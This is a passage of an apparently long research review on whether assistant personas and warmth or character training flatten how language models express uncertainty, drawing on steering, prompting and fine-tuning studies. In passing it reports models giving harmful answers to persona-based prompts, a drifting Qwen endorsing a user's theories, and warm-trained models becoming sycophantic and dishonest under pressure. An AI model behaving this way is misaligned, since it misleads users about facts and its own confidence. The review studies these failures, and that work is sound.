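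On puzzles that the model had answered with suitable doubt, suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features cut the share of correct answers from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features on the other puzzles left every answer correct. Boosting the uncertainty features to two and a half times their normal activity corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers. The boost also turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but it corrected only one of 241 numerical scores, because the model already gave the top score an average probability of 0.95.

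The researchers then set the same 20 features to fixed levels in a different task, which asked whether people could do probable and improbable things. On probable items, such as starting a fire with kindling, some answers moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain". The "very certain" answers did not change, and a stronger boost had no further effect. On improbable items, such as chopping a carrot with a sword, the answers became more doubtful as the boost grew.

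This is good evidence that a general push towards doubt need not flatten a model's expression of uncertainty. The boosted features had the same values for every item, so the differences between responses must have come from the rest of the network. A cautious persona that worked similarly could soften unlikely claims and leave likely ones alone.

Pushing a model towards certainty looks more dangerous than pushing it towards doubt. With the uncertainty features off, the model wrote "is" whether or not the evidence settled the answer, so its expression of uncertainty was flattened. Even reducing those features to three quarters of their normal activity cut suitable expressions of doubt from 99% to 69%. If other models work the same way, a bold character is more likely to flatten uncertainty than a timid one. But these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the items in the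 second task differ in how plausible an action is, not in whether the model is likely to be wrong.

### The Assistant Axis

Researchers have also found directions for personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, by combining five system prompts per role with 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the activations from only the answers that a judge model classified as expressing the role. They also recorded the models answering the same questions without playing a role.

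The roles differed mainly along one dimension, with evaluators and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant was almost at one end of this dimension but closer to the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation across the roles that a model fully adopted.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Very strong steering made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that used a persona to extract harmful answers. In models without post-training, the axis favoured helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants.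 Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from characters the model has already learned.

The models stayed close to the assistant end when discussing code but drifted away in conversations about emotional problems or their own consciousness. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the position along the axis:

> h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, h·v is the position along it, and τ is the minimum. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. This cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measures whether hedges match the evidence, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

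The study's only direct evidence about hedging comes from example conversations. In one, a user insisted that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but as it drifted from the assistant end, it began to endorse the user's theories without reservation. With the minimum in place, it kept hedging. So in this case, Qwen expressed more doubt when it stayed near its default persona. But the conversation was about consciousness, a topic on which a standard assistant may have learned to be cautious however confident it is.

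### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured the angle between the Assistant Axis and a direction for expressed uncertainty. Follow-up work has addressed other questions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the axis across nine languages and tests its effect on harmful requests, while *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines the features that separate the assistant from role-played characters. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) compares two traits and finds that steering against sycophancy also reduces warmth. This suggests that tone and substance can be hard to separate inside a model, although the result concerns flattery rather than doubt.

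Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, studied 53 traits, including "assertive" and "epistemic humility". They found that two open models showed humility by default when answering as clinicians. They also steered traits two at a time, in 171 pairs, to see which ones interfered with each other. The pairs came from a group of 19 general traits that includes assertiveness but not humility, so they did not test whether those two interfere. Their scores also measure how strongly a trait comes across, so a model that hedged every sentence could score high on humility.

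Training a model to prefer a certain word can affect its confidence in an unrelated task. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that indicates whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Steering along it made the model more or less likely to say its answers to maths problems were correct. They then used direct preference optimization to train copies of the model to pick one favourite word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The favourite word scored highest on the axis in 36.2% of trials after training, up from 21%.

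The trained models wrote fewer code comments when the researchers told them to use their favourite word in naming parts of a program, as they did when steered towards confidence. Character training teaches verbal habits with the same algorithm, so it might raise confidence in a similar way. But writing fewer comments is an indirect sign of confidence, and a habit that raised confidence throughout an answer would cause a level shift rather than flattening.

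### A constant push and a weaker link

Even if someone measured the missing angle, it would answer only part of the question. Suppose that a claim's position along a certainty direction is

> c = a + b × k

where k is the model's internal confidence in the claim, a sets the general level of certainty, and b is how strongly confidence affects wording. Steering adds the same amount to every c, so it changes a. A persona direction does the same if it points partly along the certainty direction. With a push of strength β and a cosine similarity of cos θ, it adds β cos θ to each claim. The differences between claims, which depend on b, stay as they were.

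The wording can still lose those differences, because decisiveness can't rise above 1. The table uses a common S-shaped curve, decisiveness = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ), for two claims whose values of c start at 2 and 0.

| Persona | Well-supported claim | Shaky claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Adds 2 to every claim | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Adds 4 to every claim | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
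| Cuts b to a quarter, with the same average c | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

A persona that adds 2 leaves the same gap as one that cuts b to a quarter. Subtracting 2 restores the original gap of 0.38 in the first case, but no constant push can raise the gap above 0.12 in the second. Researchers could therefore tell the two apart by steering a character-trained model back towards doubt and checking whether the lost differences return.

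Experiments on stated confidence broadly fit the picture of a constant push. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) steered small models that were rating their confidence from 0 to 100. Mistral's average ratings on four datasets ranged from 54 to 65 without steering and from 93 to 99 with the strongest upward push. That push kept the datasets in the same order but brought their averages closer together. The order changed with one weaker push, and Llama's changed even with the strongest, so the constant-push picture is only approximate. One reason may be that later layers rescale and recombine the activations, which a simple sum does not account for.

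Instruction-tuned models have little room to become more confident. The tuned Llama started at an average of 88, and the strongest upward push raised it only to 96, while an equal downward push lowered it to 11. A persona that added confidence to such a model would very soon make its claims sound almost equally certain.

Miao and Ungar also found signs of a weak link between knowledge and stated confidence. They trained two probes, simple formulas that predict a property from activations. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. The probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The model was a base version of Qwen, so the link can be weak before a model has any assistant voice, though a persona could still weaken it further.

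The link also depends on the task. With a different method for finding the directions, their similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. There also may not be a single signal of knowledge for a persona to preserve. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a direction for correct answers on one science test worked on similar subjects but not on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

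A model's internal confidence influences its behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering changed how often a model declined to answer, and that a shift in the model's confidence explained about 71% of the effect. A persona could weaken this link between confidence and behaviour.

A model playing a role can say things that it does not represent as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures who held beliefs now known to be false. They used a truth probe on which typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model speak convincingly in character but raised the score of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. Open Character Training, which Maiya and colleagues developed,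 raised it by 0.12.

Playing these characters requires the model to contradict what it has learned, while playing a cheerful or sarcastic assistant doesn't. The result proves that a persona can override the link, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary one will. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests that role-play can also change a model's internal representations. When a model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, its representation of which claims were factual flipped with each change of role.

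### What steering says about ordinary use

Steering shows what happens when someone changes a model's activations directly, but it doesn't show that a persona makes the same change in normal use. Strong steering can also move activations far outside their usual range, where the model may hedge, refuse or ramble for reasons unrelated to the property under study.

Almost any disturbance might alter how a model hedges, and comparisons with random directions help to rule this out as the explanation for a steering result. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 70B along an ambiguity direction beat most of 20 random directions in some settings, but not consistently. An experiment on personas would need the same control.

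An overall improvement in calibration is also weak evidence about flattening. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suppressed a direction for overconfidence and found that calibration error usually fell to a minimum at moderate suppression, then levelled off or rose. Correcting the general level of confidence could produce that pattern on its own.

Most of these experiments used short answers from open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of Claude or ChatGPT, whose voices most people know. But Maiya and colleagues have released their character-trained models, so a direct test is now possible. Researchers could ask each model the same factual questions before and after character training, and measure how steeply its activations rise along the uncertainty direction as its answers become less reliable. That slope would shrink if the persona flattened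 uncertainty and stay the same if it only changed the tone.

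## Experiments that assign a persona by prompt

Researchers can test a persona without changing a model's weights by describing it in the prompt. If the same model then states different confidence about the same questions, the description is almost certainly the cause. Comparing a model before and after post-training can't isolate the persona's effect. However, a persona described in a prompt may affect the model differently from one built in by training.

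In an early test, assigning a confident or cautious role had almost no effect. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, began a prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", then told GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, answer the question and state its confidence. The two roles produced similar spreads of confidence. ECE was 0.274 for the confident role and 0.281 for the cautious one, and AUROC was 0.568 and 0.595, respectively.

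The confident version got 71% of its answers right. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98%, so it had almost no room to sound surer. The word "cautious" evidently didn't lower stated confidence much. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from a single model, released in June 2023, and from one-adjective personas.

### Ten personalities and a number from 0 to 100

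Fuller descriptions of a personality change models' stated confidence. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-v3 with personas based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The study compared ten personas, one high and one low for each trait, with a default that had no persona.

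A language model wrote the descriptions, each a few sentences long. The persona with low conscientiousness is easygoing, leaves tasks until the last minute and keeps a relaxed tone. The one with high conscientiousness is organised, reliable and attentive to detail. The one with high neuroticism is anxious and voices fears and doubts.

The models rated how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The 15,523 pairs of queries and passages came from three collections that people had already rated: TREC Deep Learning 2019, TREC Deep Learning 2020 and LLMJudge. A rating counted as correct only if it matched the human one exactly. In a second prompt, the researchers repeated the persona, showed the model its own rating and asked for its confidence from 0 to 100. Three of the models rated the passages both with and without instructions to work in steps,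 and the other two only without. Across the three collections, this made 24 test cases for each persona.

Chen and colleagues summarise confidence with three scores, after dividing it by 100:

> RO = 1 − average confidence in wrong answers
>
> RU = average confidence in right answers
>
> HMR = 2 × RO × RU / (RO + RU)

RO is high when a model avoids overconfidence, and RU is high when it avoids underconfidence. HMR, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are fairly high.

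Low conscientiousness beat the default on RO and HMR in all 24 cases, but it usually made models somewhat less confident in right answers. High neuroticism also reduced overconfidence in most models and lowered confidence in right answers. Chen and colleagues single out low conscientiousness for its balance, but high neuroticism had the better HMR for GPT-4o on all three collections. High conscientiousness had roughly the opposite effect, making models more confident whether they were right or wrong.

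The table shows some of these results for the 2020 TREC collection, from prompts without instructions to work in steps. Confidence is in per cent, and the gap is the difference between the two averages in percentage points.

| Model | Persona | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gap | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Default | 97.4 | 88.5 | 8.9 | 0.206 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 95.3 | 80.0 | 15.3 | 0.330 |
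| | High neuroticism | 94.5 | 77.8 | 16.7 | 0.360 |
| | Low neuroticism | 98.2 | 91.7 | 6.5 | 0.153 |
| Llama-3-70B | Default | 94.6 | 73.4 | 21.2 | 0.415 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 92.5 | 68.0 | 24.5 | 0.475 |
| | High conscientiousness | 96.7 | 80.0 | 16.7 | 0.331 |

The low-conscientiousness persona is better evidence than the high-neuroticism persona that a manner can affect stated confidence indirectly. The high-neuroticism description includes an instruction to express doubts, so lower stated confidence may only show that the model followed that instruction. The low-conscientiousness description doesn't mention confidence, though it does include an instruction to admit to procrastination and mess, which may suggest unreliability.

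Telling a model to sound confident can have the opposite effect. The extraverted persona, which was told to speak "with enthusiasm and confidence", made GPT-4o-mini clearly less confident in its wrong ratings in five of six cases.

### Level shift or better discrimination

HMR can't show whether a persona helped a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model always states 50% confidence, its RO, RU and HMR are all 0.5. That HMR is better than nearly all of the 264 results in the study, although a reader can't tell from it which ratings to trust. Most of the models were very confident by default, so almost any persona that lowered their confidence would have improved their HMR.

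In one case, HMR improved from 0.376 by default to 0.406 with high neuroticism, even though confidence had become misleading. On LLMJudge, without instructions to work in steps, GPT-4o-mini by default had an average confidence of 87% when right and 76% when wrong. With high neuroticism, the averages were 38% and 56%, so its average confidence was higher when it was wrong. This reversal didn't occur in the model's other five cases, so it may be a quirk of one run.

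The gap between the two averages is more informative, because lowering every confidence score by ten points would leave it unchanged. It can be worked out from the published scores:

> gap = RO + RU − 1

The low-conscientiousness persona widened the gap between confidence in right and wrong ratings in 21 of the 24 cases, so it did more than subtract a fixed number of points. This doesn't prove that the models became better at recognising their errors. Confidence can't go above 100%, and the default GPT-4o was already close to that limit when it was right. A general push towards doubt would have shown up more in its wrong ratings, where confidence started lower.

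The S-shaped curve from the discussion of steering, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ), gives a rough way to check this. Here c is a certainty score without a ceiling, and a constant push changes it by the same amount for every claim. Working back from GPT-4o's averages in the table gives these changes in c:

| Persona | Change when right | Change when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | −0.61 | −0.65 |
| High neuroticism | −0.78 | −0.79 |
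| Low neuroticism | +0.38 | +0.36 |

Each persona moved c by nearly the same amount whether the rating was right or wrong, as a constant shift would. GPT-4o's wider gap on this collection therefore looks like the result of a level shift away from the ceiling. Applying the curve to averages is an approximation. An AUROC for each persona would be a better test, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

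GPT-4o's results on LLMJudge are more encouraging. When it was prompted to have low conscientiousness, its average confidence rose from 93.2% to 94.0% when it was right and fell from 82.9% to 82.2% when it was wrong. A uniform shift in confidence would have moved both averages in the same direction, so this may be a real but very small gain in discrimination.

The persona with low neuroticism is probably the closest of the ten to a commercial assistant. Its description specifies "composed, reassuring language", confidence and emotional stability. It narrowed the gap in all 12 cases involving GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, and GPT-4o's gap shrank by 27% to 36%. If this happened in ordinary conversation, a soothing manner would partly flatten stated confidence by pushing it toward the top of the scale.

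The personas also changed the models' ratings. Low agreeableness, for instance, brought most models' ratings closer to the human raters'. This complicates the comparison, because when a persona changes which answers are right, the averages for right and wrong answers no longer cover the same passages as they did without it.

This matters most for Llama-3-8B, which by default was more confident when wrong than when right in all six of its cases. Low conscientiousness brought the gap close to zero in several of them. On the 2020 collection, without instructions to work in steps, it made the model's confidence less misleading but also reduced its agreement with human raters from a Cohen's kappa of 0.064 to −0.003. A kappa of 0 is the level expected by chance, so the ratings had become useless.

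Chen and colleagues did find useful information in the confidence scores. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict human ratings from the ratings and confidence scores of all 11 conditions. Leaving out the confidence scores reduced its agreement with the human raters for every model. For GPT-4o-mini working in steps, kappa fell from 0.371 to 0.347. But this also removed the default model's confidence scores, so the drop may not be due to losing the personas' scores.

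### Experts, laypeople and demographic groups

A role can also suggest how much a person knows. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. The models answered ten questions at a time in the role of an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. In response to a separate prompt, they estimated how many of the ten answers would be right.

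The models gave higher confidence estimates when answering as an expert than when answering as themselves, and lower ones when answering as a layperson, but their actual accuracy stayed about the same in every role. Xu and colleagues conclude that the persona influences stated confidence more than performance does.

But the two prompts concerned different people. In the first, the model played the expert or layperson. In the second, it estimated how many questions someone called "A", an expert or layperson in the subject, could answer. It is sensible to expect a layperson to do worse than an expert on graduate-level physics. The estimates look biased only because Xu and colleagues compared them with the accuracy of a model that kept all its knowledge while playing a layperson. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model becomes less confident in its own answers when it adopts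 a humble voice.

The same researchers' experiment with demographic personas avoids this problem. They told each model that it was a person of a certain race, gender and age, then asked how many questions "you" could answer. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B underestimated their scores for every group, more so for women than for men. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. Accuracy again barely changed, so for two of the models the persona shifted confidence without a matching change in ability. The paper's findings on race are less reliable, because it describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others in one place and as underconfident in another.

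A model's estimate of its score on ten questions can show whether its confidence falls as questions get harder, though not which of the ten answers is uncertain. Without a persona, GPT-4o estimated its accuracy at 99% on the high-school biology questions and 51% on the expert chemistry questions, while its actual accuracy was 95% and 38%. A persona that flattened confidence would bring the two estimates closer together. Xu and colleagues focus on each role's average error, so it is unclear whether any role did this.

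### Personas and hedges in prose

The three studies discussed so far asked models for numbers, whereas Liu and colleagues tested how personas affect the wording of answers. They used cMFG to compare the decisiveness of the wording with the model's intrinsic confidence. All the prompts included a basic request to hedge when uncertain. One version also told the model to invent a persona suited to expressing uncertainty, describe it, and answer in its style. Another made the model a "shy and bashful" assistant that favoured caution, humility and hedging.

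The table gives the average cMFG scores on three sets of factual questions. In the last row, the prompt adds detailed instructions to match wording to confidence but assigns no persona.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-Mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request to hedge | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| With an invented persona | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
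| With a shy personality | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| With detailed instructions | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The invented persona raised the average by about 0.02, roughly half the gain from the detailed instructions. This small improvement may have little to do with the persona, because the prompt also included an instruction to match expressed confidence to the model's "internal state". Liu and colleagues tried five to ten wordings of each type of prompt and reported the best one, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are.

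An invented persona is also a poor stand-in for a fixed character voice, since the model could choose a new persona for every question, such as a cautious historian for one answer and a brisk sports reporter for the next. An assistant with a fixed voice has to express strong and weak claims in the same manner.

The shy assistant, a fixed personality, did no better on average than the basic request. Its score improved for Qwen, stayed the same for both Llama models, and fell for Gemini and GPT-4o-Mini. The lower scores could come from hedging the wrong claims or from very heavy hedging, since a voice that made every claim sound only 5% certain would score about 0.55. Mild, uniform hedging doesn't explain them, because making every claim sound 50% certain would have scored 0.75. The averages can't distinguish between the two possible explanations, but they give no sign that a shy manner helped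 Gemini or GPT-4o-Mini hedge the right claims.

No score in the table exceeds 0.66, and constant wording can score higher, so the prompts may mostly have changed the general level of certainty.

A persona that changes the numbers a model gives may not have the same effect on its prose. In the Big Five experiment, the models could reply only with a rating and then a confidence score, so the output never showed a relaxed or anxious voice. The experiment tested how a described temperament affects self-assessment, but it did not test how a voice affects word choice.

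Liu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence its wording conveys. They asked four models to hedge their answers to obscure trivia questions, then compared the wording with two estimates of confidence. The match, measured by cMFG, was between 0.52 and 0.59 for their usual estimate, which is based on repeated answers, and between 0.15 and 0.36 for the probability the model stated. A persona that lowers a model's stated confidence from 88% to 80% might therefore leave its hedges unchanged.

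None of these four studies includes a model released in 2026, and none compares written answers from several fixed voices without also telling the model how much to hedge. Researchers could run such an experiment with only ordinary access to a current assistant. They could give it a dry, a cheerful and a formal persona, without mentioning uncertainty in any of the descriptions, and check whether it still hedged on the claims most likely to be wrong.

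## Experiments that train a persona or tone into the model

The closest evidence comes from experiments that fine-tune a model to use a new voice and then test its answers. These experiments need careful controls because fine-tuning can change what a model knows and how it answers, as well as its tone. The best-known experiment found that models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors. No published experiment appears to have tested whether training a model to use a particular voice changes how confident it sounds about each claim.

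### Five models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Their earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the full prompts and the results for each model.

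The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, coding and advice. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply as if it came from the user's closest friend, with empathy, reassurance and informal language. The researchers instructed it to keep the facts unchanged, and they checked 50 of the rewrites. The models' warmth levelled off after two passes through this data, so the researchers tested the versions saved at that point.

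Each model answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative). It also answered 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers as correct or incorrect.

Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points describes the worse combinations of model, test and user message rather than the average.

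Some prompts also included a remark about the user's mood, such as "Nothing seems to be going right", or a wrong answer that the user believed. When the user was sad, the average gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points. The preprint's results for each model are less uniform. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to each model's error rate, averaged over the four tests.

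| Model | Plain question | Sad user | User with a wrong belief | Sad user with a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

When the prompt contained no wrong belief, sadness widened the gap for three models and narrowed it for Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The effect of sadness is therefore large on average, but its direction varies by model.

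Ibrahim and colleagues checked in several ways whether warmth itself was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points.

The most important check was to train "cold" versions of three of the models on the same conversations, with replies in a concise, unemotional style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by rewriting the warm ones to remove their warmth. Any factual mistakes introduced by the first rewrite should therefore also appear in the cold models' training data, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the warm models' errors.

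Asking for warmth in a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects. On plain questions, it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.1 points but raised Llama 3.1 70B's by 4.4 points.

### More errors, but no measure of confidence

The study did not measure hedging or confidence. Under the marking instructions, an answer was correct if any part of it matched the right answer, so "it's definitely Oran" and "it might be Oran" would have scored the same. The researchers also dropped most refusals from the analysis, including those in which a model said it didn't know.

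The preprint reports refusal counts, but they are a weak measure of doubt. The researchers found refusals by searching for phrases such as "as an AI" and "I'm sorry, but", which can reflect tone or safety training as easily as ignorance. On MedQA, refusals by the two Llama models fell from 633 to 50 and from 708 to 56, out of about 14,000 answers each. On TriviaQA, Mistral Small's refusals rose from 14 to 147.

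The sample answers include errors with and without hedges. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral Small named John Swinney without hedging, although the right answer is Alex Salmond. Asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, it wrote that many people believe he escaped, then added that there is "no definitive proof", which presents a settled question as an open one. Counting hedges would make the second answer look more careful than the first, though both mislead the reader.

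More errors can worsen a model's calibration even if its wording stays the same. If the model is already overconfident at every level of confidence, a 7.4-percentage-point rise in its error rate would add 0.074 to its expected calibration error (ECE). Whether its hedges would also become less informative depends on which claims it newly gets wrong.

In the earlier example of 20 claims, the assistant sounds 90% sure of ten well-supported claims and 50% sure of ten shaky ones. Suppose warmth training leaves this wording alone but makes two more claims wrong.

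| Version | Well-supported claims correct | Shaky claims correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Two new errors among well-supported claims | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Two new errors among shaky claims | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

ECE worsens by the same amount in both cases, but hedges indicate which claims are wrong less reliably in the first case and more reliably in the second.

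The errors that follow from a user's wrong belief probably resemble the first case, because they mostly occur on questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no belief. If the model states these wrong answers as firmly as it would have stated the right ones, its wording becomes less informative. This is an inference, because nobody has scored the wording of these answers.

The training data may also have taught the models to hedge differently. GPT-4o's instructions told it to keep the facts in each reply but did not mention how certain the reply should sound. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) finds that language models tend to increase the certainty of a text when they rewrite it, even when the rewrite is supposed to preserve its meaning. A request for reassurance could strengthen that tendency. But a friendly rewrite might equally add the polite hedges that Ulmer and colleagues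 describe. Comparing the hedges in the 3,667 original replies with those in their warm versions would show which happened, and would not require training any models.

### Warmth or fine-tuning

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged the claim that warmth causes the errors. They argue that fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations can make a model less reliable whatever its tone, because long chats differ so much from the short factual and reasoning questions in the tests. To separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning, they added a control missing from the original study, a model fine-tuned on the unaltered ShareGPT replies.

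They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions: one with the original replies, one with warm rewrites, and one with rewrites in an "adaptive" tone that was direct, firm, professional or warm depending on the request. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows the change from the untuned model in percentage points, first for the original replies and then for the warm ones, on the benchmarks that the original study also drew on. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

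| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| MedQA | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |
| MASK | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |

The warm version did better than the version with the original replies in seven of the 12 comparisons, equally well in one, and worse in four, by at most 4 points. Warmth therefore explains little of the damage in this experiment.

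This control has a weakness because the two versions differ in more than warmth. GPT-4o wrote the warm replies, while the unaltered ones came from versions of ChatGPT in use by 2023. Training on an older model's answers might itself reduce accuracy, and GPT-4o may have improved those answers as it rewrote them. A closer control would have GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a neutral tone.

The cold models in the original study come closer to that, and they kept their accuracy even though they were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues do not discuss this result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ShareGPT training is harmful whatever the tone. They trained smaller models on far more conversations, with twice the learning rate for the models whose settings are public. This heavier training might have caused general damage that the original study's lighter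 training avoided.

The reply also leaves much of the original finding untested. It used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where a warm manner has less opportunity to affect the answer than in free text. Its test of agreement with users mostly covers opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. Even the untuned models agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on this test, which left little room for warmth to increase agreement. Unlike the original study, the test did not combine factual questions with a user's wrong answer.

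Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to factual questions, but they gave these only to the untuned models and to models from a second experiment, not to the ones trained on ShareGPT. They showed that the average effect on plain questions may not be due to warmth. To find out whether the same is true of the larger errors with sad or mistaken users, the models trained on ShareGPT would have to be tested with those users too.

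### Matching the training data to the task

The second experiment used 4,803 examples from sources chosen to match the tests, including the training portions of several of the same benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers, one warm throughout and one that varied its tone by subject: direct for maths, logic and law, firm when correcting a user, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

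Most of the accuracy loss disappeared, even with uniform warmth. The warm Llama's scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA were the same as before training, and its maths score fell by only one point. This fits the argument that a mismatch between training and tests caused the earlier losses. But training on questions similar to those in a test can preserve the test score even if accuracy falls on the unfamiliar questions users ask.

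On MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, uniform warmth lowered the scores of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek by 23, 9 and 13 points. The adaptive tone did better for all three, changing their scores by −8, +20 and −6 points. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, however, uniform warmth did at least as well as the adaptive tone for every model. The matched data had no neutral version, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss on MASK came from warmth. Still, it gives some reason to suspect that using one tone for every subject has a drawback.

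Adapting tone to the subject also doesn't ensure that a model adjusts its certainty for each claim. An assistant could discuss medicine in a professional tone and still sound equally sure of a standard treatment and a speculative one. The adaptive training data assigned a tone to each source dataset but included no instruction to match the wording of a claim to the evidence for it.

In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asked which charity began in London in 1961 after an article called "The Forgotten Prisoners" appeared in *The Observer*. The untuned DeepSeek model called Amnesty International "the most likely candidate", then worked through the evidence. The adaptive version also named Amnesty, but it made two false claims just as firmly, that the article had appeared in November 1960 and that it was about prisoners in Northern Ireland. The warm version named Amnesty without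 hedging, but it avoided those errors because it gave less detail.

It is only one example, and the untuned model's tentative style may come from its training to reason in steps. Shi and colleagues did not measure hedging in any of their experiments. Most of their tests check a final answer, which need not contain a hedge. One of their system prompts tells the model that warmth must never lead it to "hedge correct answers", and it produced the highest MASK scores of the eight prompts for both models they tested. The model can follow such an instruction reliably only if it knows which answers are correct, and the instruction could remove useful hedges along with needless ones.

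They also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded empathy. A Qwen model's score for counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. This is weak evidence that rewarding a tone reduces accuracy, because the experiment had only one run and no neutral reward for comparison.

### Rewarding agreement and certainty

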